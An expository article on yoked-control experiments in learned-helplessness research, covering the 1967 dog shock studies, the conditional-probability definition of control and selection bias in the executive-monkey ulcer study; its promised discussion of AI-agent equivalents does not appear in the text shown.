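# Yoked-control experiments on escapable and inescapable shock, and their equivalent for AI agents

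## What the three-group design is for

A yoked-control experiment tests whether an unpleasant event changes an animal because of the event itself or because the animal cannot control it. One animal receives electric shocks that it can switch off, say by pressing a panel with its head. A second animal, "yoked" to the first, receives the same shocks for the same length of time, but nothing it does affects them. A third receives no shock. The experimenter then compares how all three handle a new problem that any of them could solve. Psychologists call this the triadic design. In the 1960s and 1970s, they used it on dogs and rats to trace later passivity and stomach ulcers to lack of control over shock rather than to shock alone. A few researchers have since tried to build an equivalent for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps.

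### Why an unshocked comparison group is not enough

The three-group design arose from a problem in another experiment. In the 1960s, students in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania were using dogs to test a theory of how animals learn to keep away from danger. They combined Pavlovian fear conditioning with training in escape and avoidance. In fear conditioning, the experimenter pairs a signal such as a tone with a shock until the signal alone frightens the animal. Escape means ending a shock that has already begun, and avoidance means preventing it, usually in response to a warning signal. The dogs learned both in a shuttle box, a chamber with two compartments, where they could end or prevent a shock by crossing from one to the other.

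Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, found that dogs that had gone through the fear conditioning first often could not learn the second task. In *From Helplessness to Hope*, Maier, Peterson and Schwartz describe this as largely a nuisance for the laboratory, which got around it by reversing the order of the two stages. Overmier remembered it as more striking. In a lecture published by the Society of General Psychology, he recalled that when he tested animals the day after a long series of uncontrollable shocks, most did not even try to escape, while unshocked animals ran at once.

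Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, then dropped the signal, gave dogs the shocks alone, and compared them with dogs that had received none. The shocked dogs again did badly. The comparison could not show whether this was due to the shocks themselves or to the lack of control over them, because in a Pavlovian procedure the animal's behaviour has, by definition, no effect on the shock. Overmier and Seligman thought the shocks could plausibly have left a bodily after-effect through a massive reaction of the parasympathetic nervous system (which, among other things, slows the heart). They also suggested that the dogs had learned a kind of helplessness. Both accounts predict that shocked dogs will do worse than unshocked ones, so running more dogs or trying other strengths of shock would not by itself show which was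 correct.

Their paper closed by proposing that the next experiments vary how much control the animal has. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, did so the same year. (The history by Maier and colleagues credits the comparison of escapable with inescapable shock to the earlier paper, but the earlier paper contains no dogs that could escape.)

### Three groups and two phases

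The experiment has a treatment phase, in which the three groups have different experiences, and a test phase, in which they all face the same new, solvable task. During treatment, the controlling subject can change the event by its responses. The yoked subject receives the same events as its controlling partner, whatever it does. The untreated subject is not exposed to the events before the test. Seligman and Maier gave the treatment in a harness, where dogs could press a panel by moving their heads, and the test a day later in a shuttle box. A dog that had learned to press the panel therefore still had to learn a new response in the test.

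In this version, "control" means only control over when a shock stops. The controlling dog cannot prevent a shock from starting, and it goes through the whole series. The experimenter can therefore match the two dogs by letting the controlling dog's behaviour set how long the shocks last and giving the yoked dog shocks of the same lengths.

Yoked and untreated subjects differ in both shock and control, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Controlling and yoked subjects receive the same number of shocks, of the same strength and length, but differ in whether responding has any effect, so comparing them tests the effect of control. Comparing controlling and untreated subjects shows whether shock affects an animal that was able to end it. In 1967 only the yoked dogs did badly in the shuttle box, as one would expect if lack of control, rather than shock itself, was responsible.

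Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, complain that experimenters often leave out the group that can end the shock and compare uncontrollable shock with no shock. Rats that have had inescapable shock, for example, lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less in a wheel each day. An experimenter with only yoked and untreated rats might well attribute both changes to lack of control, but rats that could end the same shocks show the same reductions. Stress hormones also rise as far, and follow the same course over time, whether or not the rat has control.

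Without the untreated group, the experimenter has no baseline. If the controlling animals do better than the yoked ones on the test, the yoked animals may have become worse at escaping, or the controlling animals may have become better at it through practice. From the start, Overmier and Seligman expected that a high degree of control might improve later learning. In the sugar-water case, an experimenter with only the two shocked groups would see no difference between them and could wrongly conclude that shock had no effect.

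The untreated subjects should share as much of the treatment phase as possible apart from the events themselves. In the rat version that Baratta and colleagues use, these animals sit in the same kind of wheel box as the others but receive no shock. The event also has to be one, like shock, that an experimenter can repeat, start quickly and stop quickly. Physical restraint and defeat by another animal do not obviously meet this requirement. For example, it is hard to see how one rat could end its own defeat by a rival while a second rat went through an identical defeat that it could not end.

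### What counts as control

"Control" is a loose word, and the design needs a strict one. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define it with two conditional probabilities. The first is the probability of the outcome given that the subject makes a certain response, P(outcome | response). The second is the probability of the same outcome given that the subject does not make it, P(outcome | no response). A response controls an outcome when

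P(outcome | response) ≠ P(outcome | no response).

When the two are equal, the outcome is independent of that response.

Each such arrangement corresponds to a point in a square, with the first probability on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. For example, the response might be pressing a panel, and the outcome might be the shock ending within five seconds. At the point (1.0, 0), every press ends the shock within five seconds, and without a press it never ends that soon. This is the simplest kind of control and the easiest to learn.

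At the point (0, 1.0), the shock never ends in time if the dog presses the panel, and always does if it doesn't. The dog therefore has complete control over whether the shock ends in time, because it can choose not to press.

At (0.5, 0.2), a dog that presses gets relief half the time, and a dog that does nothing gets it on one shock in five. Pressing therefore raises the chance of relief by 0.3. The dog has some control, though it is unreliable, and its shocks will be shorter on average if it presses.

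At (0.3, 0.3), relief comes on three shocks in ten whether or not the dog presses the panel. This point lies on the diagonal of the square, where the two probabilities are equal. A subject has no control at any point on this line, however good or bad its outcomes are. At (0.9, 0.9), for example, the dog nearly always gets quick relief but has no influence over it.

The second probability was new. Earlier learning theorists mostly studied the first, which is how often a reward followed a response. But (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same first probability, and the animal has control only under (0.5, 0.2). An animal that noticed only what happened after it acted could not tell the two apart.

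Chance could also mislead a yoked dog. If a dog at (0.3, 0.3) happens to turn its head during ten of the shocks, on average three of those ten will end quickly. But about one dog in seven will see five or more end quickly, and to that dog head-turning may seem to work rather well. To find out otherwise, it needs a longer run, and it also has to take account of the shocks during which it kept its head still. Maier and Seligman make the same point with a dog whose shock sometimes ends when it turns its head, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes ends when it hasn't turned its head. The definition concerns the experimenter's arrangement, which a short run of one animal's experience may not reflect.

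An outcome can be independent of one response and still be controllable. Take a dog that can end the shock by pressing a panel. Its tail has no connection to the apparatus, so tail-wagging sits on the diagonal, as long as the dog does not happen to wag and press together. An experimenter who measured only tail-wagging would wrongly conclude that the shock was uncontrollable. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, therefore call an outcome uncontrollable for an individual only when the equality holds for all of that individual's voluntary responses.

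No experimenter can check every response one at a time. Yoking makes this unnecessary because nothing the yoked animal does can change the timing of its shocks. However, the animal may still be able to change how much they hurt. Overmier and Seligman worried that a strapped-in dog might lessen the pain by tensing its muscles in some way, which would have been a controlling response that the equipment did not record. Partly to rule this out, they gave some dogs the shocks while the drug curare kept their muscles paralysed.

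The definition has a small ambiguity that matters when a controlling dog never touches the panel. Maier and Seligman refer at one point to all the responses a subject emits, meaning those it actually makes, and none of this dog's responses made any difference. But they also say a subject has control whenever some action open to it, or holding back from one, would change the outcome. On that reading, the dog had control and failed to discover it. I think the second reading fits the design better, but only if the experimenter also reports how many controlling subjects found the response.

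The definition applies to more than shock. Maier and Seligman apply it to puzzles in which a person must choose left or right. If both choices have the same chance of being marked correct, the puzzle is uncontrollable in the same sense as inescapable shock.

### Having no control and expecting to have none

The probabilities describe the world outside the subject, and much of the theory depends on whether the subject grasps them. In Maier and Seligman's account, the subject receives information about the relation between response and outcome, then forms a representation of that relation, which then affects its behaviour. They prefer to call this representation an expectation, and they use it to explain the behaviour. An animal that expects relief to come regardless of what it does has less reason to try, and will also be slower to notice when trying succeeds.

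The triadic design varies whether animals can control the shock and measures whether they later learn to escape. If yoked animals fail where controlling animals succeed, and the matching was sound, then control made the difference. The design doesn't directly measure what the animals learned from the shocks, so the claim that yoked animals failed because they had learned that responding was useless is an inference. The observed failure to learn escape after inescapable shock is called the interference effect, and learned helplessness is a theory of why it happens.

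In people, actual control and the belief in control are easy to separate. Maier and Seligman describe work by David Glass and Jerome Singer in which students heard a loud mix of speech and office machines. Students who could switch the noise off persisted longer at problems and proofread better than yoked students who could not. Another group had a button and were told that it would stop the noise, but that the experimenters would prefer they not press it. Nobody pressed the button, which would not have worked, and these students did as well as those with real control.

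A person can also lack control without coming to expect that this will continue. Abramson and colleagues describe several steps between lacking control and expecting to lack it in the future. The person has to perceive that past responses made no difference, settle on a cause, and form an expectation based on that cause. Two people can draw different conclusions from the same lack of control, one deciding that the task is impossible and the other deciding "I am no good at this."

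Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, measured both kinds of control in one triadic experiment. Participants received mild shocks to the hand together with bursts of noise, and tried to work out which of three keys went with each shape on a screen. The right key ended the trial early for 50 people, while no key did anything for the 80 yoked people, although the experimenters had told them that correct presses would help. Average stimulation was closely matched, at 9.18 seconds a trial for the controlling group and 9.15 for the yoked group.

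Participants rated their control five times during the experiment, and a statistical model sorted them into low, rising and medium groups based on their ratings over time. The low group included 8 of the 50 people who had control and only 42 of the 80 who had none. Those 8 pressed the correct key only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than guessing among three keys, so they seem to resemble the dog that never found the panel. People in the low group also reported more helplessness than the others, even after the analysis adjusted for their actual condition. I would be cautious about that last result because the low group also received slightly longer stimulation than the medium group (9.30 seconds versus 9.04).

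Matching outcomes can itself create a gap between actual and expected control. *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* describes an earlier experiment in which yoked participants won and lost as often as their partners and, at the end, reported no less control. The later study made the loss of control easier to notice by also changing how often rewards came. Its participants did report less control, but their outcomes were no longer matched, which is the purpose of a yoke. Meier and colleagues tried to make the lack of control noticeable while keeping the length of each trial matched. They showed the shape earlier to the yoked participants, so that the shocks continued for some seconds after a key press and participants could tell that the press had failed.

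## Running the treatment, the yoke and the test: the dog experiments of 1967

The two dog papers of 1967 appeared a few months apart and used the same apparatus. Overmier and Seligman had no group of dogs that could end the shock, and Seligman and Maier added one. Later accounts tend to simplify the experiments. Many of the complications they smooth over involve choices that anyone running a triadic experiment still has to make, such as how to match the shocks and what to do with an animal that never learns to end them.

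### The harness and the shuttle box

The harness was a hammock of rubberised cloth inside a white cubicle that reduced outside sound. The dog's legs hung through four holes, and a panel on either side and a bar across the neck held its head in place. Overmier and Seligman taped brass electrodes, coated with conducting paste, to the pads of the dog's hind feet so that the dog could not weaken the contact by moving. In the standard treatment they gave 64 shocks of 6 milliamperes, each lasting 5 seconds, with no warning signal. The gaps between shocks varied from 60 to 120 seconds. A session therefore lasted over an hour and a half, including a little more than five minutes of shock.

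The test took place about 24 hours later in a shuttle box, which had two black compartments separated by a barrier set at about the height of the dog's shoulder. Each trial began when the lights dimmed. If the dog jumped the barrier within ten seconds, it avoided the shock. If not, a 4.5-milliampere shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped or until 60 seconds had passed since the lights dimmed. A dog that never jumped received 50 seconds of shock on each of ten trials.

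The clock started when the lights dimmed, so an average time of 27 seconds means about 17 seconds of shock, and an average close to 60 means the dogs hardly ever jumped.

Overmier and Seligman could name only three things that the harness and the box had in common, which were the experimenters, the white noise and electric shock. So a dog that failed in the box could not simply have been afraid of a familiar place.

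### Producing the effect without a yoke

In their first experiment, Overmier and Seligman randomly assigned 32 dogs to four groups of eight. One group went straight to the shuttle box. The other three first received inescapable shock: the standard 64 shocks of 5 seconds, 640 shocks of half a second, or 64 shocks of half a second. The table gives the results for these groups and those from two further experiments. Each row covers eight dogs and 80 trials.

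| Treatment before the test | Failures to escape, out of 80 | Dogs that never escaped, out of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16 | 1 |
| 64 shocks of 5 s | 68 | 5 |
| 640 shocks of 0.5 s | 55 | 4 |
| 64 shocks of 0.5 s | 42 | 3 |
| 64 shocks of 5 s, stronger shock in the test | 54 | 2 |
| 64 shocks of 5 s under curare | 47 | 3 |
| Curare without shock | 13 | 0 |
| 64 shocks of 5 s, test after 24 hours | 57 | 4 |
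| The same, test after 48 hours | 18 | 1 |
| The same, test after 72 hours | 23 | 1 |
| The same, test after 144 hours | 19 | 1 |

The 16 failures in the first row are a useful baseline. Dogs new to the box do not know that jumping helps, and Maier and Seligman report that they typically took about 30 seconds of shock to get over the barrier the first time. A few early failures are therefore normal. One dog in this group never escaped.

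The group given 64 half-second shocks received only 32 seconds of shock in total, a tenth of the standard amount. Its dogs still failed on 42 trials. By the paper's test, this was not reliably more than 16, although these dogs were reliably slower to jump. The three shocked groups did not differ significantly. More shock may well produce more failure, but with eight dogs per group the experiment could not determine whether it does.

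A dog with no earlier shock barked, ran and jumped until it got over the barrier, and did so faster on later trials. A dog with earlier inescapable shock began in much the same way, but soon stopped moving and sat silently until the shock ended. Sometimes it jumped and escaped, but went back to taking the shock on the next trial. Some of these dogs jumped the barrier between trials, or at the end of the session to get out of the box, so lack of strength can't have been the reason they stayed put during the shock.

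The dogs may have failed to jump because they had got used to shock and no longer minded it enough. To test this, Overmier and Seligman gave eight more dogs the standard treatment and then raised the test shock from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamperes, close to the level at which the current would lock a dog's muscles. These dogs failed on 54 trials, far more than unshocked dogs and not significantly fewer than the 68 under the ordinary test shock. Stronger shock therefore did not restore normal escape. The evidence that it made no difference is weaker, because these dogs did fail on fewer trials, only two never escaped instead of five, and the two groups belonged to separate experiments.

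### Shock under paralysis

The other explanation was that a dog had found some way of easing the shock in the harness, such as tensing its muscles, and repeated it in the shuttle box instead of jumping. Overmier and Seligman tested this with tubocurarine, a form of curare that stops nerves from activating muscles. They injected eight dogs, ventilated them, and gave them the standard 64 shocks while they were paralysed. Another eight received the drug and ventilation but no shocks. The dogs recovered from the drug in three to six hours, and all 16 went into the shuttle box about a day after treatment.

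Dogs shocked under curare failed on 47 trials, compared with 13 for dogs given only the drug. Curare paralysed the dogs, so they could not have eased the shock by moving or tensing their muscles, and could not have carried a habit of doing so into the shuttle box. The drug alone did not cause the failures, since the dogs that were not shocked under it escaped normally.

However, paralysis does not stop brain activity. Seligman and Maier acknowledged that inactivity might somehow make shock less unpleasant, in which case the mechanism would have to be in the nervous system rather than the muscles. Robert Bracewell and Abraham Black later suggested that the start or end of a shock might accidentally punish or reward brain activity connected with movement, even when no movement followed. Maier and Seligman called this gratuitous, arguing that nobody had shown that such accidental learning occurs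 and that, if it did, it might help a dog to jump as easily as hinder it. They also accepted that the curare result has no bearing on the idea that shocked animals freeze during the test, since there is no reason to expect paralysis during the treatment to reduce freezing a day later.

The dogs that had curare without shock also help separate the effects of restraint from those of shock. The unshocked dogs in the first experiment had never been in the harness, so they differed from the shocked dogs in both respects. Bracewell (1972), in *The Effects of Prior Restraint and Noncontingent Preshock*, found that restraining rats in a harness slowed their later escape from a shuttle box whether or not he had also shocked them there. Restraint does not seem to have had this effect on dogs. The curare-only dogs had been in the harness, with electrodes attached, and did at least as well as dogs that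 had never been in it. Maier and Seligman also cite a study by Cohen in which restraint had no effect on how dogs learned to escape.

### Adding dogs that could end the shock

Seligman and Maier started their first experiment with 30 dogs and finished it with three groups of eight. In the harness, the dogs that could control the shock received 64 shocks of 6 milliamperes, without warning and about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing either head panel; otherwise it stopped after 30 seconds. All eight dogs pressed faster in the last eight trials than in the first eight, and each eventually ended the shock with a single press.

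The yoked dogs, whose panels did nothing, typically stopped pressing them after about 30 shocks. The untreated dogs had no session in the harness. A day later, the experimenters gave all three groups the same ten shuttle-box trials as in the earlier paper. If a dog failed all of the first five, they lifted it over to the other side before continuing.

| Group | Mean time to jump, in seconds | Mean failures, out of 10 | Dogs failing on at least 9 of 10 trials |
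|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlling | 27.00 | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Untreated | 25.93 | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.22 | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The yoked dogs were significantly slower than both other groups and failed significantly more often. The controlling and untreated dogs did not differ on either measure.

The controlling dogs also provided a better test of the idea that dogs get used to shock. If 64 shocks had dulled a dog's reaction, both shocked groups should have failed, but only the yoked dogs did. Punishment can't explain the difference either. A dog that happened to be moving when a shock began might have learned to keep still, but this could have happened equally in both groups, because shocks began without warning in both. Restraint can't explain it because both groups had been in the harness.

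The yoked group's average of 7.25 failures isn't typical of any of its eight dogs, which failed 58 times in total. Six of them failed on nine or ten trials each. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968), which describes the later treatment of four of these six, reports that those four had failed on all ten. The six dogs therefore account for at least 58 failures, which is the whole total, so the other two must have jumped in time on every trial. The group's average time implies that these two took between 13 and 19 seconds, which is faster than the average untreated dog.

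This all-or-nothing pattern held in the larger body of work. Maier and Seligman say that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, two thirds failed to learn and the rest looked entirely normal. Among several hundred dogs without earlier shock, about 5% failed. They suspected that a dog's life before it reached the laboratory determined whether it would fail, but the dogs were mongrels with unknown histories.

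### What eight dogs a group can support

Since the dogs fell into two kinds, it makes sense to count them instead of averaging their times. Fisher's exact test compares such counts when groups are small. It takes the total number of failing dogs as fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed.

Six of the 16 controlling and yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials. There are 8,008 ways to choose six dogs out of 16. In 28 of them all six are yoked, and in another 28 all six are controlling. If control made no difference, so that every choice was equally likely, the chance of a split this extreme in either direction would be

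56 / 8,008 ≈ 0.007.

Comparing the yoked dogs (six of eight failed) with the untreated dogs (one of eight failed) gives a weaker result. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in 464 of 11,440 cases, a probability of about 0.04. If one fewer yoked dog had failed, the probability would have been about 0.12.

The comparison that isolates control is therefore the stronger of the two. It is good evidence that the controlling and yoked dogs really differed, though it comes from only 16 dogs. The later tally of 150 dogs adds little to it, because most of that work compared inescapable shock with no shock.

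The experiment gives much less support to the claim that escapable shock does no harm. If a quarter of all dogs given escapable shock would go on to fail, a group of eight would still contain no failing dogs about one time in ten. The averages for the controlling and untreated groups are reassuringly close, but a modest harm or benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

These calculations also assume that the groups differed only in their treatment. Seligman and Maier say that they assigned the dogs in their second experiment at random, but they do not say so for the first. If hardier dogs went into one group, for instance, a small probability from Fisher's test would not show that the treatment caused the difference.

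### Shocks matched to an average

Baratta and colleagues, two of whom ran the original experiment, write that each yoked dog was paired with a single dog from the controlling group, and that its shock ended whenever that dog pressed the panel. Maier and Seligman call the yoked dogs' shocks "identical in number, duration, and pattern" to those of the controlling group.

According to the 1967 method section, Seligman and Maier instead took the mean length of the shock across the controlling group for each of the 64 trials and gave that length to every yoked dog. All eight yoked dogs therefore had the same series of gradually shortening shocks, totaling 226 seconds. The controlling dogs averaged the same total, but each had its own series.

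If seven controlling dogs press the panel after 2 seconds on one trial and the eighth takes the full 30, the mean is 5.5 seconds, and every yoked dog gets a shock of that length. This is longer than the shock seven of the controlling dogs received and far shorter than the eighth dog's. Total exposure is still equal between the groups, but no yoked dog has had the same experience as any controlling dog. Averaging also smooths out variation between trials, so a controlling dog that was quick on one trial and slow on the next had a more erratic series of shocks than any yoked dog.

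This probably did not cause the result. In their second experiment, Seligman and Maier gave inescapable shocks of a constant 5 seconds, with no matching, and dogs without earlier training in the shuttle box again failed to escape. Overmier and Seligman had seen many failures after as little as 32 seconds of shock. If the effect survives such large changes in shock length, small mismatches between individual dogs are unlikely to explain why six dogs failed in one group and none in the other.

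The mean for a trial could be calculated only after every controlling dog had completed it, so the yoked dogs must have gone through the harness later. Any change in the meantime, such as a new delivery of dogs or a more practised experimenter, would have affected only one group. With individual partners, the experimenter can run both animals at the same time and compare them as a pair. Averaging, however, prevents one very slow partner from giving a single yoked dog an unusually harsh session. Neither method removes the statistical bias that can arise because only the controlling animal's shocks depend on its own sensitivity.

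### Dogs that never learned to press

Seligman and Maier excluded six dogs. Three were in the yoked group: two had necks too small for the harness to hold them, and one died during treatment. The other three were controlling dogs. One was excluded because of an error in procedure, and two because they had not learned to end the shock, each failing to press on 18 of the last 20 trials.

There is a reason to leave out the dogs that could have ended the shock but never learned how, but doing so makes the groups less comparable. Every dog kept in the controlling group had shown that it could learn to escape a shock, while the yoked dogs didn't have to pass such a test. If some dogs are poor at learning to escape, the experimenters removed them only from the controlling group.

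They addressed the problem in a footnote. They tested one of the two dogs in the shuttle box 48 hours after the harness session, and it escaped and avoided normally. The other was too ill to test. But Overmier and Seligman had found that even dogs given inescapable shock behave normally after 48 hours, so the first dog's result does not show how it would have done at 24 hours, when the experimenters tested all the others.

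The dropped dogs had also received more shock than the average controlling dog. Eighteen failures at 30 seconds each add up to nine minutes of shock in the last 20 trials alone, while the average controlling dog received less than four minutes in the entire session.

If both excluded dogs were put back and counted as failures in the shuttle box, the comparison would be six of eight yoked dogs against two of ten controlling dogs, and Fisher's test would give about 0.05 instead of 0.007. If only the untested dog had failed, it would give about 0.01. The finding survives, but only barely if both dogs had failed. Poor learners are also unlikely to account for most of the six yoked failures, because few untreated dogs failed, and they did not have to pass a test either.

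When each controlling animal has its own yoked partner, an experimenter who drops the controlling animal can also drop its partner. This keeps the groups equal in size but does not select them in the same way, because the partner's ability to learn is unknown. It is safer to keep every animal in the main analysis and report separately on those that learned to end the shock.

### Recovery in two days and failure a week later

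To see how long the effect lasts, Overmier and Seligman gave 32 dogs inescapable shock and tested separate groups of eight after 24, 48, 72 or 144 hours. Half the dogs in each group had been under curare during the shocks, which again made no significant difference. Dogs tested after 24 hours failed on 57 of 80 trials. Those tested after 48 hours failed on 18, about as often as dogs that had never had a shock, and the results after 72 and 144 hours were similar.

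Seligman and Maier then reported an apparently opposite result. After waiting seven days, they returned the six failing yoked dogs to the shuttle box for ten more trials. Five of them did not escape on any trial.

The two findings are compatible because the dogs had different experiences between the harness and the final test. The dogs that recovered did not enter the shuttle box until after their rest, while the dogs that still failed after a week had already been tested in it once, a day after the harness. That first test was in effect another treatment, since a dog that failed all ten trials took 500 seconds of shock, more than twice what it had received in the harness, and took it in the same place as the second test. The experimenters had also chosen these six dogs for the second test because they had failed the first.

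Seligman and Maier suggested that inescapable shock leaves a dog emotionally exhausted for a time, and that the dog might come to associate this state with the shuttle box if it was put there before the state passed. Seligman and colleagues later gave a simpler account, in which the effect of one experience of inescapable shock fades, but further shocks that the dog does not escape can make its failure chronic. A direct test would need a group of dogs that had no harness treatment, received 500 seconds of inescapable shock in the shuttle box, and returned a week later. Neither paper includes such a group.

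The fading is hard to explain with a theory based on learning, since animals do not usually forget an important lesson in two days. Baratta and colleagues still list it among the original theory's difficulties. Maier and Seligman proposed that a dog's older experience of control gradually reasserts itself. They cited work by Seligman and Groves in which four sessions of inescapable shock, instead of one, produced failures that lasted at least a week. Two sessions were enough for dogs raised in laboratory cages, which had little experience of controlling anything. The proposal predicts this result, although cage-reared dogs differ from other dogs in many ways.

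Experiments on rats at first seemed to support the same view. In 1976 Maier and Seligman wrote that the effect in rats did not fade even over a week, and pointed out that laboratory rats also grow up in cages. But in *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats* (1979), Maier, Coon and colleagues found that rats' difficulty in escaping was gone within 48 hours, so cage-rearing alone evidently does not make the effect last.

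An experimenter who used the standard dog treatment and tested after two days would probably find no effect, and might conclude that control does not matter. Measuring how an effect changes over time requires a separate group for each delay, as Overmier and Seligman had, because testing the same animals repeatedly gives those that fail to escape more uncontrolled shock each time.

### Escape training before inescapable shock

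If dogs fail because they have learned that nothing they do will end a shock, then first learning that they can end it might protect them. Seligman and Maier tested this in their second experiment, with 27 dogs assigned at random to three groups of nine. The first group had ten ordinary trials in the shuttle box on the first day, 64 inescapable shocks of 5 seconds in the harness on the second, and 30 more shuttle-box trials on the third. The second group had the same shuttle-box trials but spent 90 minutes in the harness without shock on the second day. The third group began with inescapable shock in the harness and had all 40 shuttle-box trials the next day.

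Dogs that began in the harness did badly throughout the 40 trials. This extends the earlier result by showing that the poor performance was not just due to ten trials being too few for slow learners to catch up. Dogs that had escaped shock first did about as well as those that had no shock in the harness, apart from a brief setback right after the inescapable shocks. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they avoided shock by jumping at the signal, but the dogs that began in the harness failed more often to escape once the shock was on.

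The dogs with earlier escape training also pressed the head panels more often during the inescapable shocks, although pressing did nothing. They seem to have kept trying for longer.

However, ten trials in the shuttle box had given these dogs experience of shock there as well as of control. Seligman and Maier therefore ran nine more dogs after the main experiment. On the first day, these dogs received shocks in the shuttle box that jumping did not end. As before, the experimenters matched the length of each trial to a group mean, this time from the dogs that could escape. After the harness session on the second day, the added dogs did as badly in the shuttle box as those that had begun in the harness. They also pressed the panels less than the dogs with escape training. Earlier shock protected only the dogs that had been able to end it. The comparison is weaker because the nine dogs were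 not part of the original random assignment.

Even with the added group, the experiment could not separate the effect of control from that of practice, because the protected dogs had already learned to jump the barrier, the same response the test required. Maier and Seligman acknowledged that an opponent could say the early trials had simply made jumping a strong habit.

They answered with an unpublished rat experiment by Maier and Rhoades. Some rats learned to end shocks by turning a small wheel with their paws, then received inescapable shocks in a restraining tube, and finally had to run across a shuttle box and back to escape. These rats did better than rats whose first shocks had also been inescapable, but not as well as rats that had never been shocked. Turning a wheel is unlikely to train a rat to run, so earlier control itself seems to give some protection, but less than the dog experiment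 might suggest.

### Pulling dogs across the barrier

In the last of the early dog studies, Seligman and colleagues tested whether the failure could be reversed. They used four of the yoked dogs from the first experiment that had still failed after a week. They lowered the barrier to five inches. During the signal and the shock, an experimenter opened a window on the far side and called to the dog. One dog began to cross, and after 20 such trials it was escaping and avoiding reliably. The other three stayed silent and still.

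The experimenters then tied two long leashes round the neck of each remaining dog and pulled it across to the safe side on every trial. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 pulls before they began to cross by themselves, and the experimenters had to pull less hard as the trials went on. Once the dogs were crossing, the experimenters raised the barrier to its full height over 15 trials. All four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial after that, including five several days later.

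Seligman and colleagues took this as support for their theory that someone has to make a helpless dog perform the response often enough for the dog to discover that it works. The number of pulls fits their claim that such a dog is slow to notice success. The recovery also shows that the dogs had no permanent injury that prevented escape. Spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation, since these dogs had failed for weeks and three of them did not respond even with the barrier down.

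But the leashes made the dogs move as well as showing them that moving ended the shock. A dog that had merely fallen into a habit of keeping still might have recovered in the same way. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have needed another yoked group that they pulled across the box just as often, with shocks that lasted just as long wherever the dogs ended up.

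## Assigning animals to roles: executive monkeys and executive rats

A yoked experiment nine years before the dog experiments had the opposite result. *Avoidance Behavior and the Development of Gastroduodenal Ulcers* (Brady, Porter, Conrad and Mason, 1958) reports on eight rhesus monkeys kept in restraining chairs, in four pairs. One monkey in each pair could press a lever to put off a brief shock for 20 seconds. Its partner had a lever that did nothing, and received whatever shocks the first monkey failed to prevent. The schedule ran for six hours on and six hours off, day and night, for weeks. All four monkeys with working levers developed ulcers and died, while none of their partners developed ulcers.

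The controlling monkey could avoid shocks, whereas the dogs in the harness could only escape them. There was no warning signal. Each press reset a timer, and the monkey had to press again before the time ran out. To prevent every shock, it needed at least three presses a minute, or 2,160 over the twelve working hours of each day. The yoked monkey could ignore its lever, so the two animals differed in workload as well as control. The controlling monkeys also became good at preventing shocks, so both animals received few. The experiment therefore could not show much about the effects of frequent uncontrollable shock.

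*Ulcers in "Executive" Monkeys* (Brady, 1958), an article in *Scientific American*, presented the technique as a promising way to study psychosomatic disease, and the nickname stuck. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* (Overmier and Murison, 2012) attributes the public interest partly to a popular but mistaken belief that ulcers were a disease of managers and foremen. Ulcers are more common among poorer people.

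### The first four to press

Brady and colleagues started all eight monkeys on the lever schedule. The first four to start pressing became the controlling monkeys and the other four became their yoked partners, so control was not assigned at random.

This matters because the speed at which a monkey learns to press may be related to its vulnerability to stomach lesions. Sines, Cleeland and Adkins (1963) found that rats prone to stomach lesions learned to avoid shock faster than ordinary rats. If monkeys are similar, perhaps because more fearful animals react sooner to shock, then Brady and colleagues had put the four most vulnerable monkeys in one group and the four least vulnerable in the other before the experiment began.

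A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that four of the eight monkeys were going to develop ulcers whichever role they had. There are 70 ways to choose four monkeys out of eight, so random assignment would put all four vulnerable ones in the controlling group only once in 70 experiments. Now suppose instead that the first four to press get control, and that at each stage a vulnerable monkey is four times as likely as a hardy one to be the next to start. The chance that the first four are all vulnerable is then

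16/20 × 12/16 × 8/12 × 4/8 = 1/5.

So a result that would be a remarkable coincidence under random assignment becomes quite ordinary, even with no effect of control on ulcers. This can happen even if the link between pressing and ulcers is imperfect.

Yoking does not prevent this, because it gives the paired animals the same shocks without removing the differences between them. If the experimenters kept choosing animals for each role in the same way, running more pairs would only produce the wrong answer more reliably.

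Seligman and Maier made a smaller version of the same mistake when they dropped two controlling dogs that had not learned to press the panel. In both experiments, the controlling group ended up with the better learners, but the bias runs in opposite directions because the outcomes differ. Good learners should do well in a shuttle box, so dropping the poor ones favoured the conclusion that control helps. Choosing good learners for control favours the conclusion that control harms if they are also prone to ulcers. The direction of the bias depends on how the trait that influenced the assignment relates to the outcome being measured.

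Starting every monkey on the working lever also meant that the yoked monkeys could briefly control the shock before they were yoked, so they were not the inexperienced animals that the design calls for. In the dog experiments, ten trials of escape training were enough to protect dogs from the later effects of inescapable shock. It is unclear whether a short time at a working lever would protect a monkey's stomach, especially if the monkey was slow to discover what the lever did.

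A better way to ensure that the controlling animals can learn the response is to train all the animals, keep those that learn, and then assign roles at random. This removes the bias, but gives every yoked animal some experience of control. Assigning inexperienced animals at random avoids both problems, but some controlling animals then never find the response. Weiss assigned his rats at random.

### Failure to repeat the monkey result

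Foltz and Millett (1964) tried to reproduce the result with the same avoidance programme and laboratory conditions as close to Brady's as they could make them. They concluded that their findings did not support the claim that six hours on and six hours off should give rhesus monkeys ulcers.

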